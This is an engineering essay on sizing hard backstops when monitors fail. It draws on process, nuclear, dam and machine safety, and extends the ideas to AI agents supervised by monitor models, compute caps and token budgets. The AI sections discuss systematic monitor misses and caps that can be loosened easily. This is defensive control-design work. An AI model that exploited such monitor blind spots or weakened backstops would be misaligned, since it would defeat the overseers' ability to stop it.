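# Sizing compute caps, emergency shutdown and other hard backstops when monitors are unreliable

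## What a backstop is and why the monitor affects its size

A backstop is the last limit or shutdown system in a chain of protections, the one that must work after the others have failed. Examples include a household fuse, the relief valve on a boiler, and a fixed cap on the computation an AI system may use. Most systems with a backstop also have a monitor, which is anything that watches for danger and signals it. While the monitor works, the backstop has little or nothing to do, so designers may build a weaker one to save money. This is sometimes sound engineering, depending on how often the monitor fails and what happens to the backstop when it does.

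The vocabulary for working this out comes from process safety, the branch of engineering that deals with plants that handle fuel, steam and toxic chemicals. IEC 61511, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission for automatic safety systems, formally defines many of the terms. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the first edition word for word as *Functional safety* (2009), and the IEC has since replaced that edition with its own *Functional safety* (2016).

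### One vessel, two protections

A heater boils a liquid in a closed steel vessel, and the vapour leaves through an outlet pipe. A pressure sensor on the vessel sends its reading to a controller, which automatically shuts off the heater's fuel when the pressure passes a set point. This automatic shutoff is called a trip. The vessel also has a relief valve on top, in which a spring presses a disc against an opening. When the pressure inside overcomes the spring, the disc lifts and vapour escapes. This arrangement follows a rule in *Safety Systems*, Stewart and Arnold's handbook chapter on oil and gas plants, that every piece of process equipment must have two levels of protection, so that one remains if the other fails.

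Now someone restarts the plant after maintenance and leaves the outlet closed, so the pressure climbs. This is a demand, an occasion on which the vessel needs its protection. The trip should respond first. If the sensor, the controller and the fuel valve all work, the heat stops and the relief valve stays shut. If any of them fails, the relief valve has to handle the demand. The trip must also act in time. The response time runs from the start of the dangerous event until it has stopped, and includes detection, decision and action. If the vessel bursts in four minutes, a trip that takes five cannot protect it.

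The probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the chance that a protection fails when a demand comes. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 fails on average once in a hundred demands. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the risk reduction factor as the inverse of the PFD, which here is 100. Suppose the outlet stays shut by mistake once in ten years. The trip then fails about once in a thousand years, leaving only the relief valve. If the valve's PFD is also 0.01, both protections fail about once in 100,000 years.

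That last figure holds only if the two devices fail independently, which Jahanian requires for any such multiplication. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several protections at once. The Indian text of the standard gives an example that matches the vessel exactly, in which process fluid plugs both the relief valve and the sensor. If residue blocked both on one demand in a thousand, the vessel would lose all protection about once in 10,000 years, roughly ten times as often as the multiplication suggests, and no one could tell from the failure record of either device alone. One defect may also both cause the demand and disable the response if a plant uses the same make of sensor for everyday control and for the trip.

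Some faults stay hidden. A fuel valve that has rusted open seems to work until the trip tries to close it, so engineers run periodic proof tests to find such faults before the trip is needed. The opposite error, a spurious trip, is obvious at once because the controller cuts the heat when there is no danger, after a sensor has drifted. The standard classes this as a safe failure, but it also requires designers to state the highest rate of spurious trips they will accept. Two reasons are that spurious trips interrupt production and that repeated false alarms give operators a motive to bypass the trip.

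Engineers grade the reliability of an automatic safety function by its safety integrity level, or SIL. Each level covers a tenfold band of PFD. The Bureau of Indian Standards and the software company itemis list the bands below for functions that face only occasional demands.

| Safety integrity level | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
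| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A level applies to the whole chain from sensor to fuel valve, so a poor valve lowers the level even if the sensor is excellent. SIL 4 is rare, and under the standard, designers who need it should first consider changing the process or adding another layer of protection. The numbers describe only random hardware failures, which come from wear and occur at predictable rates. Systematic failures, such as a software fault or a wrong set point, have no predictable rate, so each level also includes rules for designing and testing the system.

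### Backstops that need no signal

A relief valve needs no outside signal to open, because the pressure that threatens the vessel also lifts the valve's disc. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) lists three things any safety device needs to leave its normal state: something to start it, a force to move it, and the means to keep going afterwards. Relief valves and rupture disks, which burst at a set pressure, supply all three themselves. Control rods that drop into a reactor by gravity need no other force to move them, but something outside has to release them, an arrangement the agency calls "passive execution/active initiation".

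A fuse works like a relief valve, since the excess current itself melts the wire. Two limits on AI systems are similar, except that they rely on software to count, and a counter can break. A token budget ends a language model's run after a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads and writes. A compute cap is a fixed limit on the computation that a system, run or developer may use, as a total or as a rate. The counter only measures a quantity and doesn't judge danger, so the budget stays the same even if a monitor mistakes a dangerous run for a harmless one. The counter should be fail-safe, which in the IAEA's usage means that its failure leads directly to a safe condition, so the run should stop if the counting stops.

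An emergency shutdown system is different because it needs a trigger from a monitor or from a person with a button. Even if its valves and cables work, it won't act if the sensor reads normal while the pressure climbs. Where the monitor is the only trigger, the PFD of the shutdown can't be lower than the PFD of the monitor. Fail-safe wiring solves only part of this problem. If engineers design the system to cut the heat when it loses the signal, a severed cable causes a spurious trip instead of a silent failure. But a sensor stuck at a normal reading keeps sending its signal, so the system doesn't trip.

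So an unreliable monitor can disable an emergency shutdown altogether, while a relief valve still works but is needed more often. Devices that need no signal can still fail. The IAEA warns against treating passivity as a synonym for reliability, and lists mechanical failure and wilful interference among the things that can defeat a passive device. Stewart and Arnold describe a more mundane cause. Many plants have an isolation valve beneath the relief valve so that fitters can test or remove the relief valve, which protects nothing if someone leaves the isolation valve closed. They recommend locking or sealing the isolation valve open. A compute cap has the same weakness if any engineer can raise it with one line of configuration. Triggered systems also have the advantage of precision, because a good monitor stops only harmful runs, whereas a budget ends useful ones too.

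### Which direction is safer

A larger size makes some backstops safer and others more dangerous. A relief valve protects better with a wider opening because it releases vapour faster. A compute cap protects better when it is lower, since less can happen before the limit is reached. A shutdown system protects better when it stops more and stops it faster. For AI systems, shutdown capacity means how much running work the operator can stop, how fast, and by how many independent routes. Weakening a backstop therefore means fitting a smaller valve, raising a cap, or accepting a shutdown that is slower or stops less.

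A backstop can also be too conservative. An oversized relief valve can let out so much vapour that the pressure drops at once and the disc slams shut, then lifts again when the pressure rises. Stewart and Arnold call this chattering; it wears out the valve and reduces its capacity. Similarly, a cap can be so low that ordinary work keeps hitting it, which is the equivalent of a constant spurious trip. A generous relief valve costs some extra steel once, but a strict cap takes away useful computation on every run that needs more than the cap allows. The commercial pressure to trust the monitor and relax the backstop is therefore probably greater for caps than for valves.

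### What the designer can do with the monitor

Credit is how much a designer reduces the backstop's required strength because a monitor and its trip exist. The designer starts from the unmitigated load, which is what the backstop must handle if no monitor, trip or operator helps. Suppose the heater boils off ten tonnes of vapour an hour at full power, and the hot metal still boils off two tonnes an hour just after the trip cuts the heat. The unmitigated load is then ten tonnes an hour.

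The designer can size the valve as if the monitor did not exist, and fit one for ten tonnes. Stewart and Arnold do this for the closed-outlet case, in which the valve must pass the entire design flow into the vessel. Nobody's safety then depends on the trip alone, but the trip is still worth having because it prevents most of the events that would open the valve, and so most of the releases into the neighbourhood.

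At the opposite extreme, the trip replaces the valve. *Maximise the Use of Your Existing Flare Structures* (Prophet, Melhem and Stickles, 2008) describes such trips, which must be at least as reliable as the mechanical relief device they replace. Refineries have traditionally used them against runaway reactions in certain reactors, where a safety valve is ineffective anyway. In the boiling vessel, this would swap a backstop that needs no signal for one that a monitor has to trigger, so the monitor's errors would become the backstop's errors.

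Giving the trip partial credit is awkward for a single vessel, because the trip either cuts the heat or does not. A valve sized for five tonnes is needlessly large if the trip works and too small if it fails. The designer can instead relax the reliability required of the remaining protection while leaving its capacity unchanged. The standard restricts even this, because the risk reduction factor claimed for an ordinary control system that does not meet its design rules must be less than 10, which is below SIL 1.

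Partial credit makes more sense where many loads share one backstop. Prophet and colleagues worked on a refinery where 340 relief devices fed a single flare, the stack that burns off escaping gas. The owner wanted to add more than twenty large loads without rebuilding the main pipe. They chose twelve high-integrity trips. With all the trips working, every vessel stayed within the pressure code, and combinations of failed trips would break the code no more often than a tolerable frequency set in advance.

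In an invented example, ten distillation columns share a flare, and a power cut upsets all of them at once. Each column has a trip with a PFD of 0.01 that cuts its heat and so removes its load on the flare. If the designer gives the trips no credit, the flare must take the gas from all ten columns. A flare sized for two columns is too small only if three or more trips fail together. If the trips fail independently, that happens in about one power cut in 9,000. But if one wrong setting, copied to all ten controllers, disables every trip in one power cut in a thousand, the flare is too small about ten times as often as the designer calculated. This kind of partial credit therefore depends more on the trips failing independently than on how reliable each one is.

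### The same parts in AI systems

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, and its monitor is often a second model that reads its actions. The trip halts the agent's run or withdraws its access. Token budgets and compute caps correspond to the relief valve, and a demand occurs when the agent begins something dangerous that its developer never authorised. Backstops were rarely needed when models mostly answered one question at a time. By 2026 developers were running large numbers of agents for hours, faster than people could read what they did, so automatic monitors did much of the watching. In September 2026 an automatic shutdown failed in actual use. A developer who sets a cap now faces the same choice about credit as the refinery, but the choice is harder because a model that overlooks one type of harmful action will probably overlook it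 in every copy and every run. Such failures are systematic, and the SIL table has no numbers for them.

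## Working out the load the backstop must carry without the monitor

To find the unmitigated load, the designer lists the credible dangerous events, calculates the load each would put on the backstop without the monitor or any other safeguard, and takes the largest. The arithmetic is usually easy. Errors come from leaving events off the list, and they are hard to notice because the calculation looks complete without the missing events.

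### Listing the events

For pressure relief, most engineers start from Standard 521 of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which covers common causes such as fire, a blocked outlet and loss of cooling. *Seven Deadly Sins*, an article in The Chemical Engineer, points out that API wrote its table of causes for oil and gas plants, so a designer in another industry who deletes the irrelevant rows can still miss a cause. The article recommends asking how the pressure in a closed vessel could rise at all, for example because energy enters from outside, and then looking for equipment that could make that happen.

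Prophet and Houston's *Pressure-Relief System Design* describes a study of one petrochemical unit by their employer, the consultancy ioMosaic. Too little relief capacity accounted for 41% of the inadequacies. External fire and control valve failure, which engineers commonly analyse, produced very few undersized valves. Most came from events that the original designers had left out, such as someone opening the bypass around a control valve or liquid expanding as it warmed in a closed heat exchanger, and from blocked outlets on equipment whose owners had raised the throughput without recalculating the relief load. In 2002 a distillation tower exploded at First Chemical in Mississippi, and US investigators found that its safety valve was too small to prevent the overpressure. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, says in *Relief systems / vent systems* that plants should document the basis of every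 relief design and include it in their procedures for modifications.

When working out the load, the designer deliberately assumes that devices that would reduce it do nothing, but that devices that would increase it work. *Impact of emergency shutdown devices on relief system sizing and design* (Goyal and Al-Ansari, 2008) gives the example of a steam-driven pump that returns condensed liquid to a column. The pump would keep running through a power cut and hold the relief flow down, except that an automatic system may stop it to save steam for the rest of the plant. The designer has to assume that this system works, because stopping the pump increases the relief load.

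The size of the relief opening depends on the kind of fluid as well as the amount. Crowl and Tipler write in *Sizing Pressure-Relief Devices* that a mixture of liquid and vapour needs an opening two to ten times the size needed for either alone.

### One column and its relief valve

Williams and Donovan (1997) work through a power cut at a single distillation column in *Reliability-based approach reduces flare design relief load*. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom of the column, and a water-cooled condenser removes the heat at the top. The power cut stops the pumps and the condenser, but the steam keeps flowing, so the column takes in 25 million British thermal units (Btu) an hour that it cannot get rid of. Each 100 Btu turns a pound of liquid into vapour, so the relief valve must pass 250,000 pounds an hour, or about 113 tonnes. Cutting the heat to a fifth of normal reduces the flow to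 50,000 pounds an hour.

Williams and Donovan would still size the valve for 250,000. They don't count on an operator to close the steam valve by hand, because they put the chance of failing to do so within five minutes at 0.9. The operator would be under stress and in a part of the plant that is normally empty. An automatic shutoff fails much less often, but when it does, the valve being sized must handle the full flow.

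Goyal and Al-Ansari, who worked at Bahrain's refinery, say engineers commonly size individual valves without counting on operators or trips. Firth (2016), in *Unpicking Oversimplification*, reports that under API 521 engineers start from the same assumption even when they simulate how the event develops over time.

### The shared flare

A refinery connects many relief valves to one header, the pipe that carries escaping gas to the flare. To size the flare, designers pick one emergency, such as a power cut or a loss of cooling water, and add the flows from the valves it could open. They may also allow for flows that peak at different times. Adding up the rated capacity of every valve would require an enormous flare, built for an event that, as Goyal and Al-Ansari remark, only very elaborate sabotage could cause. The single-emergency calculation doesn't rely on a monitor until the designer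 takes credit for trips by subtracting the flow they should prevent.

| How the designer totals the flare load | Does the total depend on trips working? |
|---|---|
| Rated capacity of every valve on the site | No |
| Expected flow from every valve that one emergency could open | No |
| The same flows, allowing for peaks at different times | No, if the simulation leaves the trips out |
| The same flows, less those that trips should prevent | Yes |

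The second and third rows are both reasonable versions of the unmitigated load. Firth's simulation of the Milford Haven refinery came close to the third, but it left the ordinary controllers running, partly because they send gas to the flare themselves. The refinery had expanded repeatedly since 1973, but its flares had not been rebuilt to match. The simulation allowed two old flare systems to stay in service, with a set of recommended changes, when conventional calculations might have judged them inadequate.

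Different parts of the backstop can also reach their largest load in different events. In a pressure relief system, a site-wide power cut may determine the size of the header, while the outlet pipe of a single valve may carry its largest load when that valve opens alone. *Overlooked Factors in Pressure Relief Systems Design* lists the single-valve case among those that designers neglect.

Engineers have disagreed about the table's last row since at least the 1990s. Williams and Donovan support it. Rebuilding a flare can cost several million dollars, and local authorities refused one refinery on the US West Coast a permit for a larger one. Williams and Donovan would accept a flare being overloaded once in 10,000 years, which is about a 0.5% chance over 50 years. In five studies they found the existing flares adequate after some improvements to trips and utilities. *A Realistic Approach to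 Relief Header and Flare System Design* (2015) adds that flares in operation often perform better than calculated.

Williams and Donovan also estimate that at a reasonably well-maintained refinery, an emergency in which every trip and operator response fails would happen once in ten trillion years, hundreds of times the age of the universe. A rate that low almost certainly comes from multiplying failure rates as though the trips had no faults in common.

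Goyal and Al-Ansari accept credit in principle but advise refinery managers against taking it. Their best argument is that a flare that is too small can endanger several units at once. Gas backs up in the header, and the back pressure reduces the flow through the relief valves connected to it, so one power cut can put vessels in several units over their pressure limits together. Refineries plan their firefighting on the assumption that only one unit will be in trouble at a time. A full-sized header also tolerates some sludge after years of disuse. As with the boiling vessel, some flow continues for a while even after a successful trip.

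They are less convincing when they treat the header as one more relief valve, arguing that an engineer who thinks a valve necessary should not shrink the header because the valve will rarely open. The two differ because a failed trip puts the full load on its own valve but only a fraction of the total on the flare. Their complaint that no standard permitted the practice is also out of date. By 2016, as Firth reports, API 521 listed trips and operator intervention as possible "load reduction credits" for flares, though it gave little guidance on how to claim them.

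On balance, flare credit seems defensible if the designer writes down the unmitigated total first and then shows the trips' share being subtracted. Otherwise nobody can tell later how much of the flare's apparent capacity depends on the instruments working. Shortcuts hide this dependence, including the popular rule of assuming that only the trip guarding the largest load will fail. Goyal and Al-Ansari point out that under this rule an owner could connect new units without limit, as long as none was bigger than the largest already there.

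### Assuming that part of the backstop is broken

The calculations above take the valve or the flare to be in perfect order. Nuclear and dam engineers are more pessimistic.

A reactor's control rods absorb neutrons, and inserting them all stops the chain reaction. Reactivity measures how far the reaction is from just sustaining itself, and it is negative when the reaction dies away. The shutdown margin is how far below zero reactivity would be with the rods in. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Shutdown margin*, calculates it as if the strongest rod assembly, a cluster of rods that moves together, had stayed fully out. The US Department of Energy (DOE), in *Reactor Operation* (1993), calls this the stuck rod criterion and says the required margin is typically one to five percent.

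Suppose that all the rods together are worth 8% of reactivity, that the strongest rod alone is worth 1.5%, and that 4% is needed to offset the reactivity the core gains as it cools. Any rod might stick, so the designer assumes that the strongest one does. The official margin is then 2.5%, although it would be 4% if every rod dropped.

An NRC text on the shutdown margin adds a further allowance for uncertainty when engineers have calculated the margin but not tested it. One plant's operating rules, in the NRC's files, tighten the limits on how far operators may insert the control rods in normal running if the measured strength of the rods, not counting the stuck one, is too low. The limits are needed because the part of a rod already in the core can't add to the shutdown in an emergency.

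The allowance for one stuck rod does not cover a fault that holds back all the rods, so a second, independent system must protect against that. In pressurized water reactors, according to an NRC text, this system uses boric acid dissolved in the coolant, which also absorbs neutrons.

The Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *Directive on the Safety of Water Retaining Facilities* (2017) applies an "n - 1" rule to the gates and outlets that carry floodwater past a dam. The operator must show that the dam can handle the flood expected once in 1,000 years, starting from the highest operating water level and with the most effective gated outlet out of action. Water drawn off through the turbines counts only if the operator can show that it would keep flowing throughout the flood. The directive also sets a more extreme flood, which one method for new dams obtains by making the inflow 50% larger and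 50% longer. Embankment dams must still pass this test with one outlet missing, while concrete dams may count every outlet, probably because water running over the top washes away earth much faster than concrete.

With *n* equal gates, the rule means building *n*/(*n* − 1) times the required capacity, which is twice the capacity with two gates, 1.5 times with three, and 1.11 times with ten. A backstop with more parts therefore needs less spare capacity to allow for a broken one, provided that the parts fail separately. NS Energy, a trade publication, reports that many engineers have a less strict requirement of at least three gates, any two of which can pass 70% of the design flood. Three equal gates would then need a total capacity of 105% of that flood, compared with 150% if two had to pass all of it.

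The convention of removing exactly one part becomes more lenient as the number of parts grows, because two failures among fifty rods are far more likely than two among three gates. It also doesn't account for failures with a shared cause. *Reliability principles for spillway gates and bottom outlets* observes that designers commonly add spare equipment but less often consider common-cause failure. The Swiss directive addresses such failures by calling for a separate emergency power supply and gates that staff can always operate by hand.

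Process engineers can do the same. At Milford Haven, Firth added a hidden fault, such as a seized control valve, to each emergency wherever possible. He usually added only one because a plant with every possible fault at once would not be a credible starting point.

### The load that builds up before a stop takes effect

A relief valve has to match a rate of flow, while a triggered stop has to finish in time because the danger grows from the moment the event begins.

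Process safety time is the interval between the failure that starts an event and the harm that follows if no protection acts. For the boiling vessel it was four minutes. Suppose the pressure takes 150 seconds to reach the trip's set point, the controller takes 5 seconds to confirm the reading, the fuel valve takes 10 seconds to close, and the hot metal pushes the pressure up for another 40 seconds. The response time is 205 seconds, which leaves a margin of 35 seconds. Most of the four minutes passes before the pressure reaches the set point, so comparing only the valve's 10 seconds with the four minutes would greatly overstate the margin.

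Machine safety has a formula for the same problem, with distance in place of pressure. A light curtain is a row of beams that stops a machine when someone breaks one of them, and it must stand far enough away that the machine has stopped before a hand arrives. The International Organization for Standardization covers this in ISO 13855, whose third and current edition is *Safety of machinery* (2024). Pilz, in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, gives the new formula:

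S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

- S is the separation distance between the curtain and the hazard. Older texts call it the minimum distance.
- K is the speed at which the person approaches.
- T is the overall system response time, from the moment the sensor reacts until the machine has reached the intended safe state.
- DDS is the reaching distance, which is how far a hand can get through or past the curtain before the curtain reacts. It replaces the allowance C of the previous edition, as Controls, Drives & Automation explains.
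- Z covers any further supplements.

Suppose a person approaches a press at 1.6 metres a second. The light curtain needs 0.03 seconds to react, the controller 0.05 and the press 0.32 to stop. T is therefore 0.4 seconds, in which the person covers 640 millimetres. With 100 millimetres for fingers that slip between the beams and a supplement of 50, the curtain must stand at least 790 millimetres away. If the brake then wears until the press needs 0.64 seconds to stop, the distance rises to 1,302 millimetres. With the curtain still at 790 millimetres, a hand could reach the press before it stops, but a test that checks only whether the press stops would miss this because the curtain still detects every hand and the press still stops every time.

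ISO leaves out running, jumping and falling. Someone running at four metres a second covers 1.6 metres in the same 0.4 seconds, so choosing K means deciding which events are credible. If one curtain guards several hazards, the designer calculates a distance for each and uses the largest.

The formula assumes the sensor works. To size a triggered stop without its monitor, the designer has to replace the monitor's detection time with the detection time of whatever else would raise the alarm. For the vessel, this might be an operator on an hourly round, who would come far too late, so the vessel also needs a relief valve. For an AI agent, it might be an outsider who complains after the agent has been working for hours. The load is then everything the process can do in that longer time at its highest rate. If the danger feeds on itself, as in a runaway chemical reaction, the load grows faster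 than the delay. A quantity that doubles every minute is 32 times as large after five minutes.

### What too strong a backstop costs

Doubling every answer to allow for uncertainty has its own dangers. An oversized relief valve may chatter, and Prophet and Houston warn that chatter can lead to catastrophic failure of the system. They attribute the problem to the pipework rather than the valve's size as such, because research found that the layout of the inlet and outlet pipes strongly affects stability. Anyone who fits a larger valve for safety should therefore check the pipes again.

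Overestimating the load on a flare makes everything downstream more expensive. *How to Avoid over Designing of Flare System* traces the effect from the valves to the headers, the drums that catch liquid, their pumps and the stack. In its case study, a more careful calculation removed the need for a new flare. Firth worries that a huge bill for a doubtful hazard will tempt managers to adjust the assumptions until they no longer have to pay it. The plant would then keep running with a hazard that nobody has properly measured.

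Stops that trigger too easily lose output each time they trip, and they tempt staff to bypass them. Goyal and Al-Ansari judge the risk of bypassing by comparing the rate of false trips with the rate of real demands. They accept one or two false trips a year if real demands are about as frequent, because operators then take each trip seriously. But if a real demand comes once in ten years and a false trip every year, ten out of eleven trips are false, and they expect operators to bypass the system at the first opportunity. A bypassed trip has a PFD of 1, so tightening a set point to add safety can end up removing the protection. When real demands are that rare, Goyal and Al-Ansari would pay for more redundancy to bring the rate of false trips down towards the rate of real demands.

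## Calculating how often a monitor and its automatic trip will fail

Sizing a backstop for the unmitigated load means assuming that every trip fails. Trips usually work, but a designer who wants to rely on that has to estimate how often they fail. This depends on how quickly the parts break down, how often someone tests them, and how many of them a single fault can disable. The formulas are short, and most of the work is getting realistic inputs for them.

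### The chain from sensor to valve

Suppose the PFDs of the boiling vessel's sensor, controller and fuel valve are 0.004, 0.0005 and 0.0088. The probability that all three work is 0.996 × 0.9995 × 0.9912, or 0.9867, so the PFD of the whole trip is 0.0133. Adding the three PFDs gives the same answer to four decimal places. Addition is a good approximation when the PFDs are small. It is slightly conservative because it overestimates the total by counting twice the rare demands on which two parts fail together.

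The valve accounts for two thirds of the trip's total PFD. Even a perfect sensor would only lower it to 0.0093, so the money is better spent on the valve. Prophet and colleagues got a similar result for automatic systems that respond to the liquid level in a vessel. With yearly tests, a system with no duplicate parts was 89.4% reliable. Duplicating only the final element, the part that acts, raised this to 92.5%, and duplicating everything raised it to just over 93%.

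A trip for an AI agent is also a chain, in which a model reads the agent's actions, a rule turns the model's output into an alarm, and a command stops the run.

### Hidden faults and the test interval

Let λ be the rate at which hidden, dangerous faults such as a seized fuel valve appear, and τ the time between proof tests. Just after a test the valve works. After *t* hours the chance that it has seized is about λt, and just before the next test it is about λτ. A demand may come at any moment, so the designer averages a line that climbs steadily from zero to λτ:

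PFD = λτ / 2

With two hidden faults per million hours and a test every 8,760 hours, λτ is 0.0175 and the PFD is 0.0088. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* also interprets this average as the fraction of the test interval during which the function cannot respond. For this valve, that is about 77 hours a year when the trip does not work and nobody knows it.

Monthly tests would reduce the PFD to 0.0007. With yearly tests, it rises to 0.0175 by the day before each test, which is twice the average and outside the SIL 2 band. If nobody ever tests the valve, the chance that it has seized after twenty years is about 30%.

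One plant rarely has enough failures to estimate λ from its own records. Lundteigen and Rausand estimate that a plant with 25 components of the same type might find a failed one about every two years, which is close to the expected frequency at two faults per million hours per component. Engineers therefore pool records across plants. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF publishes a widely used handbook of failure rates. Its *New handbook reliability data for safety equipment* describes how specialists sorted some thirty thousand maintenance notifications and work orders by hand for the handbook.

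The simple formula leaves out the hours when the trip is down for repair or testing but the plant keeps running. Bypassing the trip for 24 hours a year adds 0.0027 to the PFD, almost a third of what hidden faults contribute.

The original estimate also assumes that the proof test finds every fault. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) separates hidden faults that a proof test reveals from those that only a real demand reveals. For example, a test may show that a valve closes without showing that it seals against full pressure. If the yearly test finds 90% of faults and the rest are found only at an overhaul every ten years, the tested faults contribute 0.0079 to the valve's PFD and the others contribute 0.0088. The total is about 0.017, nearly double the original estimate, and just over half of it comes from the 10% of faults that the test misses.

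### Two channels and the faults they share

A channel is a complete chain that can trip the plant by itself. With two channels, the trip fails only if both have failed. The chance of this at time *t* after a test is (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the test interval. For the numbers above, the average is 0.0001, almost ninety times lower than the 0.0088 for one channel. Squaring 0.0088 would give 0.00008, which is too low because the chance of failure peaks for both channels at the same time, just before the test.

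All of this assumes independence. Let β be the share of each channel's faults that strike both at once. The shared faults behave like those of a single channel, so the formula becomes:

PFD = ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

With β at 10%, the first term is 0.00008 and the second is 0.00088. The total is about 0.001, ten times the figure for independent channels, and more than nine tenths of it comes from shared faults. In this model, adding a third channel would nearly eliminate the first term but leave the second unchanged. This slightly overstates the failure probability, since some faults disable two channels but not the third. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a correction factor for this that depends on the number of channels and how many must work.

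More frequent testing, unlike adding another channel, reduces both terms. For their level systems, Prophet and colleagues found that a fully duplicated system with quarterly tests would have reached SIL 3 without common causes, but was only 98.5% reliable (SIL 1) once common causes were included. A system with no duplication reached SIL 2 with monthly tests.

The result depends a good deal on β, which is harder to measure than λ because shared failures are rare. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated β from operating experience and supplied checklists for particular types of equipment. A designer without such data should at least check how the result changes when β doubles.

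### Salem, February 1983

Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had two reactor trip breakers in series. Opening either one would cut the power that held up the control rods, and the rods would drop into the core. On 22 February 1983, while operators were starting the reactor, the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. The operators had seen the level falling and shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later, so nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed.

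The plant restarted, and on 25 February both breakers failed again. This time operators shut the reactor down manually after 25 seconds. According to *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), the owner discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when NRC inspectors' questions led staff to go back to the computer printout.

The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* estimates how close the plant came to an accident. The model it uses normally gives the first breaker a 0.0015 probability of failing, and the second a 0.19 probability of failing if the first has failed. The probability that both fail is therefore 0.00028, compared with about 0.000002 if they failed independently. The analysts then treated both breakers as failed and assumed a one in ten chance that the operators would not shut the reactor down by hand, which gave a core damage probability of 0.0023 for each event.

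Dircks attributes both breakers' failures mainly to the same cause, wear in the device that released each breaker's latch, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. The plant had run no preventive maintenance programme for the breakers since their installation. A breaker on Unit 2 had already failed a test in August 1982, and one failed to open in a real trip on 6 January 1983. Staff then cleaned and lubricated the devices on Unit 1, but they did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations, and the work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety. About six weeks later both breakers jammed. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* describes as the largest fine up to that time.

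Each breaker also had a second release device, a shunt trip, which worked on a different principle but responded only to the manual command. NRC's *Issue 75* lists the changes that followed, including a requirement that the automatic signal also operate the shunt trip at reactors of this type. At a meeting with the agency's task force, recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr asked how a diverse shutdown system fit a problem caused by poor maintenance and management. The question was fair, because people who neglected one device could neglect another. Still, the breakers opened on both days when the operators gave the manual command, which suggests that a different mechanism was worth having even in a badly maintained plant.

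### How many clean tests a claim needs

A trip with a PFD of *p* will pass *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that a trip's PFD is below *p*, the tester needs it to pass enough trials in a row that a trip with a PFD of *p* or higher would pass them all less than 5% of the time.

| PFD to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
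|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The middle column is approximately three divided by the PFD. Supporting a claimed PFD of 0.01 with yearly tests of one valve would take 299 years. In practice, the evidence therefore comes from many similar valves or from a test bench, and someone has to argue that those trials apply to this valve.

Before Salem restarted, the supplier tested the new release devices 25 times and plant staff tested them ten more times after installation, all without a failure. Treated as 35 trials of one device, these results support a PFD below about 0.08, a limit far too high for a nuclear plant. The NRC also wanted a longer bench test and said it would demand a detailed justification for any test shorter than 2,000 cycles. That test was meant to check the maintenance programme and help decide when to replace parts, but 2,000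 cycles without a failure would also support a PFD below 0.0015 by the same calculation.

These figures hold only if the trials resemble real demands. Testing a new, clean, freshly lubricated latch reveals little about how one that has gathered dirt for months will perform. By the time investigators examined the failed Salem devices, someone had apparently lubricated them, and nobody could make them fail again. Even success in real use was weak evidence of reliability, because the breakers had worked in real trips on 20 February, two days before they jammed. Testing may also add to wear, since Dircks lists more frequent operation than the designers intended among the likely causes.

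### Faults that have no failure rate

Similar devices develop random hardware faults at different times. One valve may seize years before its neighbour, but across enough valves failures occur at a fairly steady rate, λ. A design error is present in every copy from the first day and has no effect until the right conditions arise. Then every copy fails, including a second channel of the same design, and fails again whenever those conditions return. The formula λτ/2 doesn't describe these failures because they don't depend on the time since the last test.

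*Calculation of PFD using PDS method* (Lundteigen and Rausand) deals with this by adding a separate probability for failures that tests do not affect. If that probability were 0.005 for the fuel valve, the total would be about 0.014 with yearly tests and 0.006 with monthly ones, and more frequent testing could never bring it below 0.005. This added probability is hard to estimate. A failure rate taken from maintenance records probably includes some of these failures already, so *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) lists what fraction of the rate is random hardware failure for each type of equipment. This helps with a familiar valve in a familiar service, but new software has no such records.

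Goyal and Al-Ansari complained in 2008 that shutdown systems had not delivered the reliability their designers promised. Systems that passed rigorous factory tests did worse on site, and Goyal and Al-Ansari suspected the software. Repairs were also slow because refineries had to wait for the supplier's specialists, and they ran with the trip bypassed in the meantime. A language model used as a monitor has no parts that wear out, so λ covers almost none of its misses.

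The failure at the Buncefield oil depot, north-west of London, began with a design error and a misunderstanding about a padlock. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the accident, reports that the tank's level gauge stuck at 03:05, which disabled all three of its alarms. An independent switch above the alarm levels was meant to shut the pipeline valves, but it failed too, and from 05:37 petrol poured out of the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, just after six o'clock. The explosion and fire injured over 40 people but killed no one.

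Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever to simulate a full tank, then returning it to horizontal, where a padlock was supposed to hold it. Because the same model could also detect low levels, the lever had a lower position, which disabled a switch that was guarding against high levels. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After a test, the lever could drop, or someone could leave it down. The proof test, which should have reduced the PFD, could therefore raise it to 1 until the next test. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

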